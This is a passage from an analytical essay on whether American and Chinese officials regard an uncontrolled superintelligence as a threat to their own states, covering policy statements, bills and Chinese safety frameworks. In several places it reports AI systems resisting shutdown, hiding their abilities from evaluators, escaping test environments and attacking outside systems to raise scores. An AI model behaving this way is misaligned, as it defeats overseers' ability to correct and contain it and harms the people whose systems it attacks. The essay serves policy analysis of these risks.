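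Scientific agreement seems to matter most when restraint requires a large sacrifice. Nixon did not need a precise forecast of an epidemic and even gave unpredictability as a reason for stopping, whereas Weinberger treated uncertainty as a reason to leave policy alone. Experts disagree about loss of control at least as widely as they did about nuclear winter, and giving up superintelligence could be a great sacrifice, so an official who wants to wait for better evidence will find it easy to do so.

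One of Nixon's likely motives does apply to superintelligence. As the strongest nuclear power, the United States had an interest in discouraging weapons that might help weaker states catch up. For the same reason, it might prefer a world without superintelligence, which could make its armed forces, the strongest in the world, obsolete. But the United States also leads in AI, and its officials may expect superintelligence to extend their country's advantage.

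### The limits of the Cold War parallel

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect" but wants the United States and China to negotiate a détente that includes arms control for AI. He notes that the Soviet Union was unwilling to discuss limits until it had caught up, but he thinks China should want talks now because it is behind and vulnerable to an American attack. The Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in the 1940s, though, and it built a bomb. Ferguson himself fears that China might respond by seizing control of Taiwan's chip industry.

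Cold War arms agreements limited weapons that each government trusted itself to control, and each side mainly feared what the other might do. Even nuclear winter was a danger only if somebody fired the weapons, so a state could own thousands of warheads for decades and protect itself by not using them. But a superintelligence might escape while its builder is still testing it, and a promise never to use it in war would not protect anyone from that.

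Nixon could also order the destruction of America's biological weapons because the government owned them and no company was selling them to the public. Ferguson cites estimates that capital spending on AI could reach $9 trillion over five years. A president who wanted to do the same with AI would have to stop private companies from finishing systems their investors had paid for.

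## Do American officials accept the argument?

President Trump has shown no wish to stop AI companies from finishing their systems. His White House mentions the dangers of AI but mostly treats them as a reason to stay ahead of China. Some members of Congress accept the argument more fully, but they have less power to act on it than the White House does. They regard loss of control as a danger to the United States itself, and a few have proposed restraint at home.

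A change in the government's vocabulary makes officials' statements harder to interpret. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. An official who calls super intelligence a matter of national security may therefore only be talking about AI in general. The change could also hurt advocates of restraint, because a ban on superintelligence now sounds like a ban on AI.

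### Before Trump's return

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements about the worst dangers of advanced AI. Among its American examples, the plainest warning about loss of control came from a scientist, Yoshua Bengio. He told a Senate committee in 2023 that loss of control might become possible within a few years if someone gave an AI a goal that implied preserving itself.

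The politicians were vaguer, and none of them described an American laboratory losing control of a system that then harmed the United States. Representative Don Beyer said that Congress could not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. Four senators from both parties asked congressional committees to work out how likely AGI was and how dangerous it would be. Another four, including Mitt Romney and Jack Reed, proposed a framework for extreme risks, but the passage that Wasil and Durgin quote is about adversaries and terrorists using AI to make weapons.

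Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that some officials acknowledged them, but not how many. It is still a useful baseline, because the politicians in it rarely said the danger applied to their own country.

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. It named three dangers to look for, including a model that evaded human control by deceiving people. Biden was therefore treating loss of control as a danger from American systems. But the order did not restrain developers, who could keep building as long as they reported their tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

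### Vance's answer on a pause

Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, asked Vice President JD Vance in May 2025 whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He also said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters in which a race with China can end with AI killing nearly everyone.

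Vance reasoned like a player in a trust dilemma who expects the other side to race. He didn't dismiss the danger, and his only stated objection to a pause was that China might not join it. On a generous reading, he regards loss of control as a threat to the United States and would consider restraint if China could prove that it was also holding back. But he may only have been answering Douthat's hypothetical question. He also assumed that China would control whatever it built. If control is as hard as Tegmark believes, Beijing would not control its AI either, and so could not use it to enslave Americans.

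His prepared speeches have been less open-minded. At an AI summit in Paris three months earlier, he warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the speech as an example of the "Regulation Sacrifice", its term for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In September 2026, after a summer of incidents, Vance still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

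### Trump in the autumn of 2026

Trump sounded more dismissive than Vance in September. When reporters in Ireland asked him on the 13th whether the industry could slow down, he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The News International's *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ are fueling growing concerns over AI* (2026). He was responding to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, and said AI would bring "more good than bad", according to *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (Hagstrom, 2026).

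He went further that month in a telephone call to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. With the audience listening, he told Huang that robots would not be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, which quotes the call, also reports that he accused critics of AI of playing into the hands of people who might include the Chinese. An official who believes this sees no danger to weigh against the benefits of racing.

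By mid-October, Trump was saying that AI must not become "too super", according to RT's *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet, so the report deserves some caution. If it is accurate, this was the closest he had come to suggesting a limit on AI's capabilities, though he attached no policy to it.

Trump gave his fullest answers in November, in an interview with Douthat for the television programme *60 Minutes*. It aired days after Trump's party lost both the House and the Senate, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). Douthat asked why the disaster scenarios that AI developers describe did not worry Trump. Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) quotes two replies that are hard to reconcile. Trump first said, "So we're racing China, and that makes it worth the risk." When Douthat asked whether he thought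 the risk was unreal, Trump said it was "not nearly as real" as people claimed.

Someone who thinks the race is worth the risk accepts that the risk exists, so advocates of restraint can answer that if the United States lost control of a superintelligence, it would also lose whatever it hoped to win. That answer won't persuade someone who thinks the risk is mostly talk, who needs evidence about AI systems that an argument about strategy can't provide.

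Trump also told Douthat that he did not mind guardrails. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he was open to working on them with the Democrats, but not if they put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said of super intelligence that "we have to be careful" and that it had "some bad elements". Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* quotes him promising in the same speech to oppose "anything to control or stifle SI". He was talking about governments controlling the industry, but rules for the industry are the main way a government could make sure that people control their machines.

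### Prosecutors as a safeguard

Trump told Douthat that the risk "can be managed" and said the Justice Department would manage it. He said officials had heard that somebody was "doing something bad with AI", called that person and told them to get ready for jail. When Douthat pressed him, Trump agreed that the person led one of the big AI companies and had completely changed course afterwards.

If a company was being reckless with a dangerous system and the government made it stop, that would be the kind of restraint the own-security argument recommends. But Trump would not say who the person was or what the company had done. His story is about a wrongdoer who could be deterred by the threat of prison. That threat may make executives more careful, which would help before a loss of control, but it would do nothing about a system that had already escaped. A company can also lose control of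 a system while obeying every law.

His other remarks follow the same pattern. According to *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, he has argued that law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. Misuse is a real danger, but it requires a person in control of the system.

### Being first as the plan for safety

The government's main measures have been an agreement with the industry and a new task force. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An audit could reveal that a company's engineers no longer understood or supervised their systems,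 but the company would still decide how to respond.

Five days later, Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump told it to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. It has 120 days, until about the end of January 2027, to review the risks, the opportunities and the existing law.

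Clayton, a lawyer who used to chair the agency that regulates financial markets, had already rejected a pause. In a television interview on 30 September, he said that letting other countries develop the technology while the United States backed away would be a poor strategy, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He thought consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with many of the harms. He also compared AI to aviation, where the government had promoted both the industry and safety.

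Both comparisons weaken his argument when applied to superintelligence. Product liability lets injured people sue a manufacturer after the fact, which works only if the injury is limited and the courts still function. Aviation regulators do much more than the accord does. They forbid airlines to carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until its manufacturer has shown that it is safe, which is close to what Tegmark wants for AGI.

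Clayton's best argument is that leading makes the country safer. According to Khaleej Times, he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that "being first will better enable us to address those risks". He meant risks both "identified and unidentified", "particularly from our adversaries". This is a short version of Aschenbrenner's case for a large lead.

But Aschenbrenner wanted a lead so that the United States could use some of it for safety, perhaps by pausing development for six months. Trump told Douthat that China was a year behind. If so, the United States could pause for six months and still be ahead, not in the "deep second position" he fears. A government that values its lead for the sake of safety should be able to say when it would use it, and neither Trump nor Clayton has.

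The lead may also be smaller than Trump believes. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. He concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for an advantage that lasts only months. Clayton could reply that a narrow gap is a reason to hurry. That would be consistent, but he would be admitting that the lead leaves little time for safety.

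The government also tests some models before their release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this in 2024 with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security. A month later, the White House published *Winning the Race*, a plan that recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems. Its rationale was that armed forces cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. The White House had clearly considered the problem of control, though mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence.

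Testing before release comes too late for a system that escapes during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale in July 2026. The companies agreed to testing voluntarily, so officials who found something alarming would also have to persuade them to hold the model back.

### The Pentagon's committee

Congress has required the Pentagon to think about AGI. Section 1535 of the defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and most of its other members are senior officers and officials. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text, which gives the committee tasks including these:

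- forecasting which technologies could lead to AGI;
- writing a policy for adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist;
- studying how commanders could override AI by technical or other means;
- assessing whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and planning defences against its use.

The law does not contain the phrase "loss of control." It covers what adversaries might do with AGI, but doesn't directly address what an American AGI might do to the United States. As Lawfare points out, it also does not define AGI. The committee could still take up the subject, because its duties include reducing the risks of systems that approach AGI, and the possible need for a commander to override a machine suggests that it might disobey. Congress has therefore mentioned the danger indirectly and left the Pentagon to decide whether it threatens the country.

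Secretary Hegseth has said that, for military AI at least, moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. The administration's spending plans fit that view. Its 2027 defence request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The money could pay for ordinary uses of AI, so the request does not prove that there is a race to superintelligence. Still, officials who feared their own systems would want to know what those computers would run.

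The Senate Armed Services Committee wants people to remain responsible for what military AI does. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a framework that the committee approved in June 2026 as part of the next defence bill. In it, the committee stresses human judgment over autonomous weapons but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Such a rule guards against a badly designed weapon or a careless officer. It would also give some protection against a superintelligence, because a system that cannot fire weapons without a person's approval has fewer ways to harm its owner. Danzig doubted that such approval would be much of a safeguard as machines became faster and more complex.

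### Members of Congress who name the danger

Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, tried to add a stricter rule. She filed her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) on the same defence bill in June, less than three weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It would make the Pentagon review catastrophic risks from its own use of AI, among them the loss of control over systems that resist shutdown and that nobody can reliably contain. It would also forbid the Pentagon to develop, buy or use an advanced system that, without human authorisation, could:

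- substantially improve its own capabilities, again and again;
- resist shutdown, evade oversight or deceive the people in charge of it, whether or not it succeeded;
- copy itself, or acquire large amounts of computing power or money;
- break into or damage critical infrastructure.

Foushee's proposal comes close to turning into law the argument that uncontrolled superintelligence threatens the state that builds it. She identifies the danger in the American government's own systems and would limit the government because of it. But the limits would apply only to the Pentagon, so a private company could still build a superintelligence as long as the armed forces did not pay for it or use it.

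Her definition of an advanced system is also very broad, covering anything trained with more than 10²³ computing operations. That would include GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The ban extends to systems that could do these things after foreseeable modification, so a strict reading might rule out most of the best models. Defence officials who want AI quickly would resist that. A filed amendment may not get a vote, and the two chambers still had to agree on the whole bill when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* described the negotiations.

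Some members of Congress raised this concern before the incidents of 2026. In June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Representative Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked the witnesses whether any country, "including our own", might lose control of a superintelligence that everyone would then have to contend with. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released before people knew it was safe. Mark Beall, a witness who used to direct AI policy at the Pentagon, wanted America to win the competition over commercial and military AI but thought a race to superintelligence would have no winner.

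Tokuda's question is a good example of an official treating loss of control as a danger to her own country. It is more striking because she asked it in a committee that focuses on China. But asking a question at a hearing does not commit anyone to a policy, and most of the discussion was about how to stay ahead of China.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went further in September 2025 with their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar companies from releasing an advanced system without taking part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The tests would look for signs of loss of control, including attempts by a system to get round its shutdown mechanisms. The department would then recommend permanent rules to Congress. The bill would restrain American developers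 partly because its sponsors fear the developers' own systems, but it focuses on releasing systems rather than building them.

The bill also shows that members of both parties are concerned about control. Support for developing AI quickly has also been strong in Congress. In May 2025, the House voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China, as Abiri recounts. The measure did not become law.

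### After the incidents

Members of Congress became more willing to slow AI down in the summer of 2026. Khaleej Times describes a souring mood in Washington, as voters who feared AI would take jobs and upend society pressed lawmakers to curb it. The escapes by OpenAI's agents added to that pressure. A lawmaker who responds to this pressure may vote for the same bill as one who fears an uncontrolled superintelligence, but might lose interest if the labour market improved.

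Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. After Alexandr Wang's warning in November, Sanders asked whether the country shouldn't do everything possible to prevent AI from "becoming independent of human control", according to Common Dreams. In the same statement, he also attacked the greed of technology companies and called for a national halt to new data centres. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona urged Congress to rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027.

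Sanders and Ansari accept restraint more fully than anyone in the executive, since they would stop American companies without waiting for China. Ansari is a Democrat, and Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats. The Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, so Sanders and Ansari will find it easier to get hearings and votes. They still face a president who opposes anything that would stifle the industry, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Not all Democrats want a ban, either. A bargain based on Trump's remark that he does not mind guardrails is more likely, and it might look more like Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme.

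### What Trump's shift might mean

The most hopeful reading of Trump's record is that he is slowly coming to accept the danger. He called it a hoax in September, but by November he was urging caution and offering to discuss guardrails. He gave the subject to his intelligence chief and, by his own account, threatened a company head with prison. A president who feared losing control but expected China to race regardless might talk much as Trump does, because he would want to look determined until he was sure China would stop too.

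The evidence better fits a simpler explanation, that Trump softened his tone because his party had lost an election in which AI had become unpopular. He has not said what guardrails he would accept. When Douthat asked him directly about the disasters that developers fear, he talked about punishing a person and beating a country. He says AI is dangerous, but he has not clearly described a danger from American systems that no American controls. Vance came closer to describing one in 2025 than Trump had by late November 2026.

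### What officials may believe in private

Wasil and Durgin warn that public statements give no insight into what policymakers tell one another. Officials have reasons to hide their fears. A defence secretary who said that American laboratories might lose control of their systems would alarm allies and investors, and would give China an argument to use against the United States. Officials also have reasons to exaggerate, since a frightening speech attracts attention and perhaps a larger budget. An unprepared answer like Vance's "I don't know" is probably better evidence of what officials think than a speech that several departments have edited, but it is only one official's remark.

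Former officials can speak more freely than serving ones. Mike Mullen and Susan Rice signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence after leaving government. Their signatures are not good evidence that serving officials privately agree, because people who sign such statements are not a random sample of their former colleagues. Some former officials who speak out, like Beall, now work for groups that campaign on AI.

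Anonymous interviews could get closer to officials' private opinions. In 2024, Gladstone AI delivered a report on the dangers of advanced AI that the State Department had commissioned. The company had spoken to more than 200 people, including government officials and employees of AI companies, and it recommended legal limits on the computing power used for training. The report carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the government's views. Because Gladstone combined officials' answers with everyone else's, readers can't tell how many officials were worried, or about what. A more useful survey would ask serving officials separately about a Chinese superintelligence, a stolen American one and an uncontrolled American one, and then ask what they would give up to prevent each.

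Two official documents may soon provide better evidence. The Pentagon's steering committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, within days of the deadline for Clayton's review. The committee must publish the unclassified part of its report, though it may put its more candid judgments in a secret annex. If its members think the danger at home is serious, they could say what the armed forces would do if an American company could not shut down its own system, and who would have the authority to act.

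## Do Chinese officials and experts see loss of control as a threat to China?

Chinese officials write about AI escaping human control more often than the White House does. Regulators have included the danger in official guidance since 2024, and Xi Jinping raised it in a speech in July 2026. But officials usually mention it in long lists of risks that also include deepfakes, unemployment and American export controls. China's security minister seems to worry far more about American AI than about China losing control of its own.

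### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. English speakers who work on AI tend to use "safety" for accidents and misbehaving systems, and "security" for spies, thieves and hostile states. A Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean either, or may see no difference. Translators have to choose, and both choices appear on the title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), where *anquan* is translated as "Safety" in the document's name and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the name of the committee that wrote it. TC260 is a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet and AI.

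The word's breadth affects what counts as a risk. TC260's list of dangers inherent in AI technology includes models that refuse their users' instructions and unnamed countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a commentary on a South Korean news site, concludes that Americans fear technology escaping human control, whereas Chinese officials fear it escaping the order of state and society. The contrast is slightly overstated, because TC260 lists both fears, but it explains why a Chinese official might answer a question about AI safety by complaining about export controls on chips.

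AI also fits into the "holistic" idea of national security that Xi has promoted since 2014. This idea extends national security beyond armies and spies to the economy, culture and technology, and puts the Communist Party's hold on power first. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, appealed to it in an article about AI, translated into English in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026). Campaigners in London had to persuade ministers that superintelligence was a security matter, but China already treats AI in general as one. A Chinese official who calls AI a security matter has therefore not necessarily accepted any claim about loss of control.

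The Chinese Communist Party has its own reason to fear losing control of AI. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace article, Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's. The party tolerates no rival centre of power at home, so it would be unlikely to welcome an AI that became one.

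### What the official texts add up to

Few of the Chinese texts that mention loss of control, or the wider risks of AI, bind anyone:

| Date | Text or statement | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Technical guidance |
| 2025 | Revised national emergency plan | Tells public bodies what to prepare for |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Technical guidance |
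| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents from the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry | Government policy, with a mandatory standard still at the drafting stage |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | No legal force, but officials take direction from it |
| 1 September 2026 | Warning by Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official | None |
| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Technical guidance |

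In the first framework, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with people for control (CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). This is a fairly complete description of the danger Western researchers have in mind. But it concerns the distant future, and TC260 also had a diplomatic purpose. The official English text, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), presents the framework as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing hopes to use to shape international rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares this version to a declaration of principles.

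The following January, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the remark. MIRI wants an international halt to superintelligence and collects encouraging statements, so its selection is not a fair sample of what Chinese leaders say. Ding did not say what the danger would be, but he blamed the race itself, as Tegmark does.

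The government also brought AI into its national emergency plan in 2025. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) shows how emergency planning might apply to loss of control. The paper defines a catastrophe as at least billions of dollars of damage, in line with the worst tier in China's plan for natural disasters, and describes two ways AI could cause one. Someone might use it to build weapons of mass destruction, or an AI might evade its creators, gather resources and copy itself. Emergency planning is a sensible response to both, but it does not commit the government to preventing either.

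Framework 2.0 made loss of control more prominent. TC260 now thought AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it sought power, which is close to the jump that worries Katzke and Futerman. The framework also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", and recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. This recommendation is better evidence of concern about Chinese AI than the passage on self-awareness, because an emergency switch is mainly useful to someone who thinks their own system might need stopping.

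In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new version of the framework a "major leap" because its core aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that he wrote that the framework guards national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. The law professor Hong Yanqing likewise explained the principle as a guard against runaway AI that could threaten human survival. Neither man makes policy, but the regulator would not have published Wang's commentary if it found his interpretation embarrassing.

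"Loss of control" has more than one meaning in these documents. TC260 also uses the term for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which it worries AI could teach terrorists to make. In that scenario, the terrorists would be in full control of the AI.

The May 2026 policy uses the phrase in a third way. It names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and calls on developers to get better at discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. It also says users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. CNA calls these provisions rules, while The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* calls them guidelines. The policy aims to contain small failures. If a developer can block an agent and recover, nobody has lost control in the sense that matters to the own-security argument.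 An earlier Chinese report on agent security had the same emphasis. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, it dealt mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another.

Two months later, Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". MIRI's July edition also quotes him as saying that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists published by Stanford University, calls this his first known mention of loss of control of AI specifically. In January, he had raised the danger at a Politburo study session, but about future technologies in general. The specialists doubt that he meant what Western researchers call alignment, the problem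 of giving an AI the right goals. Their best clue that he did is his distinction between risks inherent in AI and secondary ones, since a system with the wrong goals is inherently flawed.

On 1 September, Wang Lihong of the CAC called for particular vigilance about advanced models that escape test environments, get round safety limits and attack real systems outside. The first framework had discussed a hypothetical future, but Wang was describing more or less what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face in July.

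TC260 made the same shift two weeks later in Framework 3.0. The framework reports that some models have disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, others have hidden their abilities from evaluators, and some have broken out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 writes in the preface that AI has begun to speed up its own development by improving itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. It does not set a red line for this process, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to make a fully automatic version of it the main red line of MAIM.

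Xi had called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in order to strengthen security, prevent abuse and keep AI under control. In the new version, TC260 repeats this list almost word for word under its principle on loss of control. Once the leader has used a phrase, its appearance in other Chinese documents is therefore weak evidence that the writers reached the same view independently.

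### Whose AI do they fear?

All these frameworks advise developers in China, which implies at least some concern about Chinese systems. Chen Yixin's article of 13 September 2026 has a different emphasis. Chen runs the Ministry of State Security, which combines foreign intelligence with secret policing. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* calls his article one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI.

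Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen listed six major risks:

- propaganda and rumours that threaten the party's political security;
- AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- espionage and leaks of data;
- American technology controls and alleged monopolies;
- the use of algorithms to make decisions in governing society;
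- the effects of AI on military operations.

The list does not include an AI that no one controls. Most of the risks involve human enemies, such as "hostile forces" that fabricate political rumours or foreign agencies that collect state secrets, and they could do these things with AI that obeys them. A Brookings Institution researcher quoted in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) gives another example, a fake video in which Xi appears to announce something he never said.

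Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He did not accuse anyone of using them against China, and he did not mention China's own hacking operations. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told Infobae that Beijing sees AI safety as a matter of rivalry rather than as a shared humanitarian mission. Chen's article fits that description well. By itself, it would suggest that China fears American AI for much the same reasons Aschenbrenner fears Chinese AI.

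TC260 warns that an agent with a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack other computers, and that this could cause widespread damage without warning. If an American agent did that to a Chinese power company, an American loss of control would harm China even though no American intended it. Chinese officials could therefore demand more caution from American laboratories while feeling fully confident about their own.

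They would have trouble justifying that confidence. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the limits of a British government test environment, according to researchers cited by CNA. Chinese companies also release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Open models appeal to officials who dislike depending on closed American systems, but TC260 acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards and that nobody can fix every copy at once. Chinese officials could not order a dangerous model shut down if it were already on thousands of computers abroad.

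### What Chinese experts tell the government

The Chinese experts who worry most about loss of control are often scientists, and some have access to the leadership. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later, he warned in Shanghai that AI might escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. The newsletter does not show that he gave the Politburo the same warning.

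At the same Shanghai conference, leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which called for red lines and for research into AI that is safe by design. It came from a series of dialogues that Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University helped to found. Such eminent signatories make it hard to dismiss the fear as peculiarly American. Their signatures are weaker evidence of the government's views, because scientists who attend a dialogue on AI safety are likely to be worried already. The scientists have also turned their attention towards misuse. At their meeting in London in April 2026, they signed a statement warning that groups with limited technical skills might acquire some of a state's hacking methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026).

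In autumn 2025, an expert at a leading Chinese national security think tank also warned that people could lose control of AI and that technology could lead great powers to misjudge each other, according to AI Safety in China. These dangers resemble Katzke and Futerman's first two barriers, war and loss of control. Such think tanks can have influential readers. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), for example, is attached to Chen's ministry. But its analysts may also discuss risks that the minister does not rank highly, and what they publish may differ from what they write for him.

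Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that superintelligence could threaten human survival and that the State Council, China's cabinet, should have legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems. According to AI Safety in China, he wants strict conditions on this power to prevent abuse. British MPs found that their own law lacked a similar "power to stop". Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, where the party trains its officials, uses the Chernobyl accident as a metaphor for the kind of AI disaster that a state should design against. The comparison fits the argument that uncontrolled superintelligence threatens the state that builds it, since Chernobyl's reactor contaminated the country that had built it.

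Other specialists consider loss of control less urgent. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and how mature the technology was. It judged that loss of control over AGI would be very severe but was unlikely soon, and gave it "medium-low" priority. It gave "medium" priority to data leaks from chatbots in some industries, which would do far less harm but were already likely. Ranking risks this way is reasonable for dividing up this year's work but poor for handling a danger that could end the state, because by the time the danger looks likely there may be little time to prepare. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring, and it made its ranking before the incidents of summer 2026.

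Some senior advisers reject slowing AI development. Gao Wen, who sits on the national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that development was what mattered and that China should not restrict AI because of one fear or another, according to the Russian news agency TASS, which cited the South China Morning Post. At the same forum, Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation. TASS also reports his argument that people made AI, so it is an engineering system and not a force of nature beyond their control.

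Gong's argument is weak, because engineers also designed Chernobyl, and they design aircraft in much more detail than the inside of a language model. Gao would restrict systems that can change their own goals or go beyond the limits of their design, and this exception is more important than his headline. Tegmark wants to forbid exactly those systems, so Gao may be closer to him than either would expect. They probably disagree about whether ordinary progress leads to such systems. If it does, Gao cannot protect ordinary progress while restricting the systems it leads to.

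Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety consultancy, thinks that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently. He thinks Beijing treats AI like electricity or the car, as useful and manageable through regulation, and not as a "god-in-a-box". He told AFP that recent jumps in capability, incidents that served as "warning shots" and the automation of AI development had made safety a higher priority for the government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*. Tse advocates work on AI safety, and his company publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, so the newsletter and his interviews are effectively a single well-informed source.

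It is unclear how much any of these experts matter. According to Geopolitechs, much of the academic debate has had limited influence on policy. Official accounts of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, support this view. In a November 2025 conference report, Chinese and foreign experts warned of losing control as AI approaches superintelligence and proposed emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments. Yet according to AI Safety in China, the official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

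### AI in every industry

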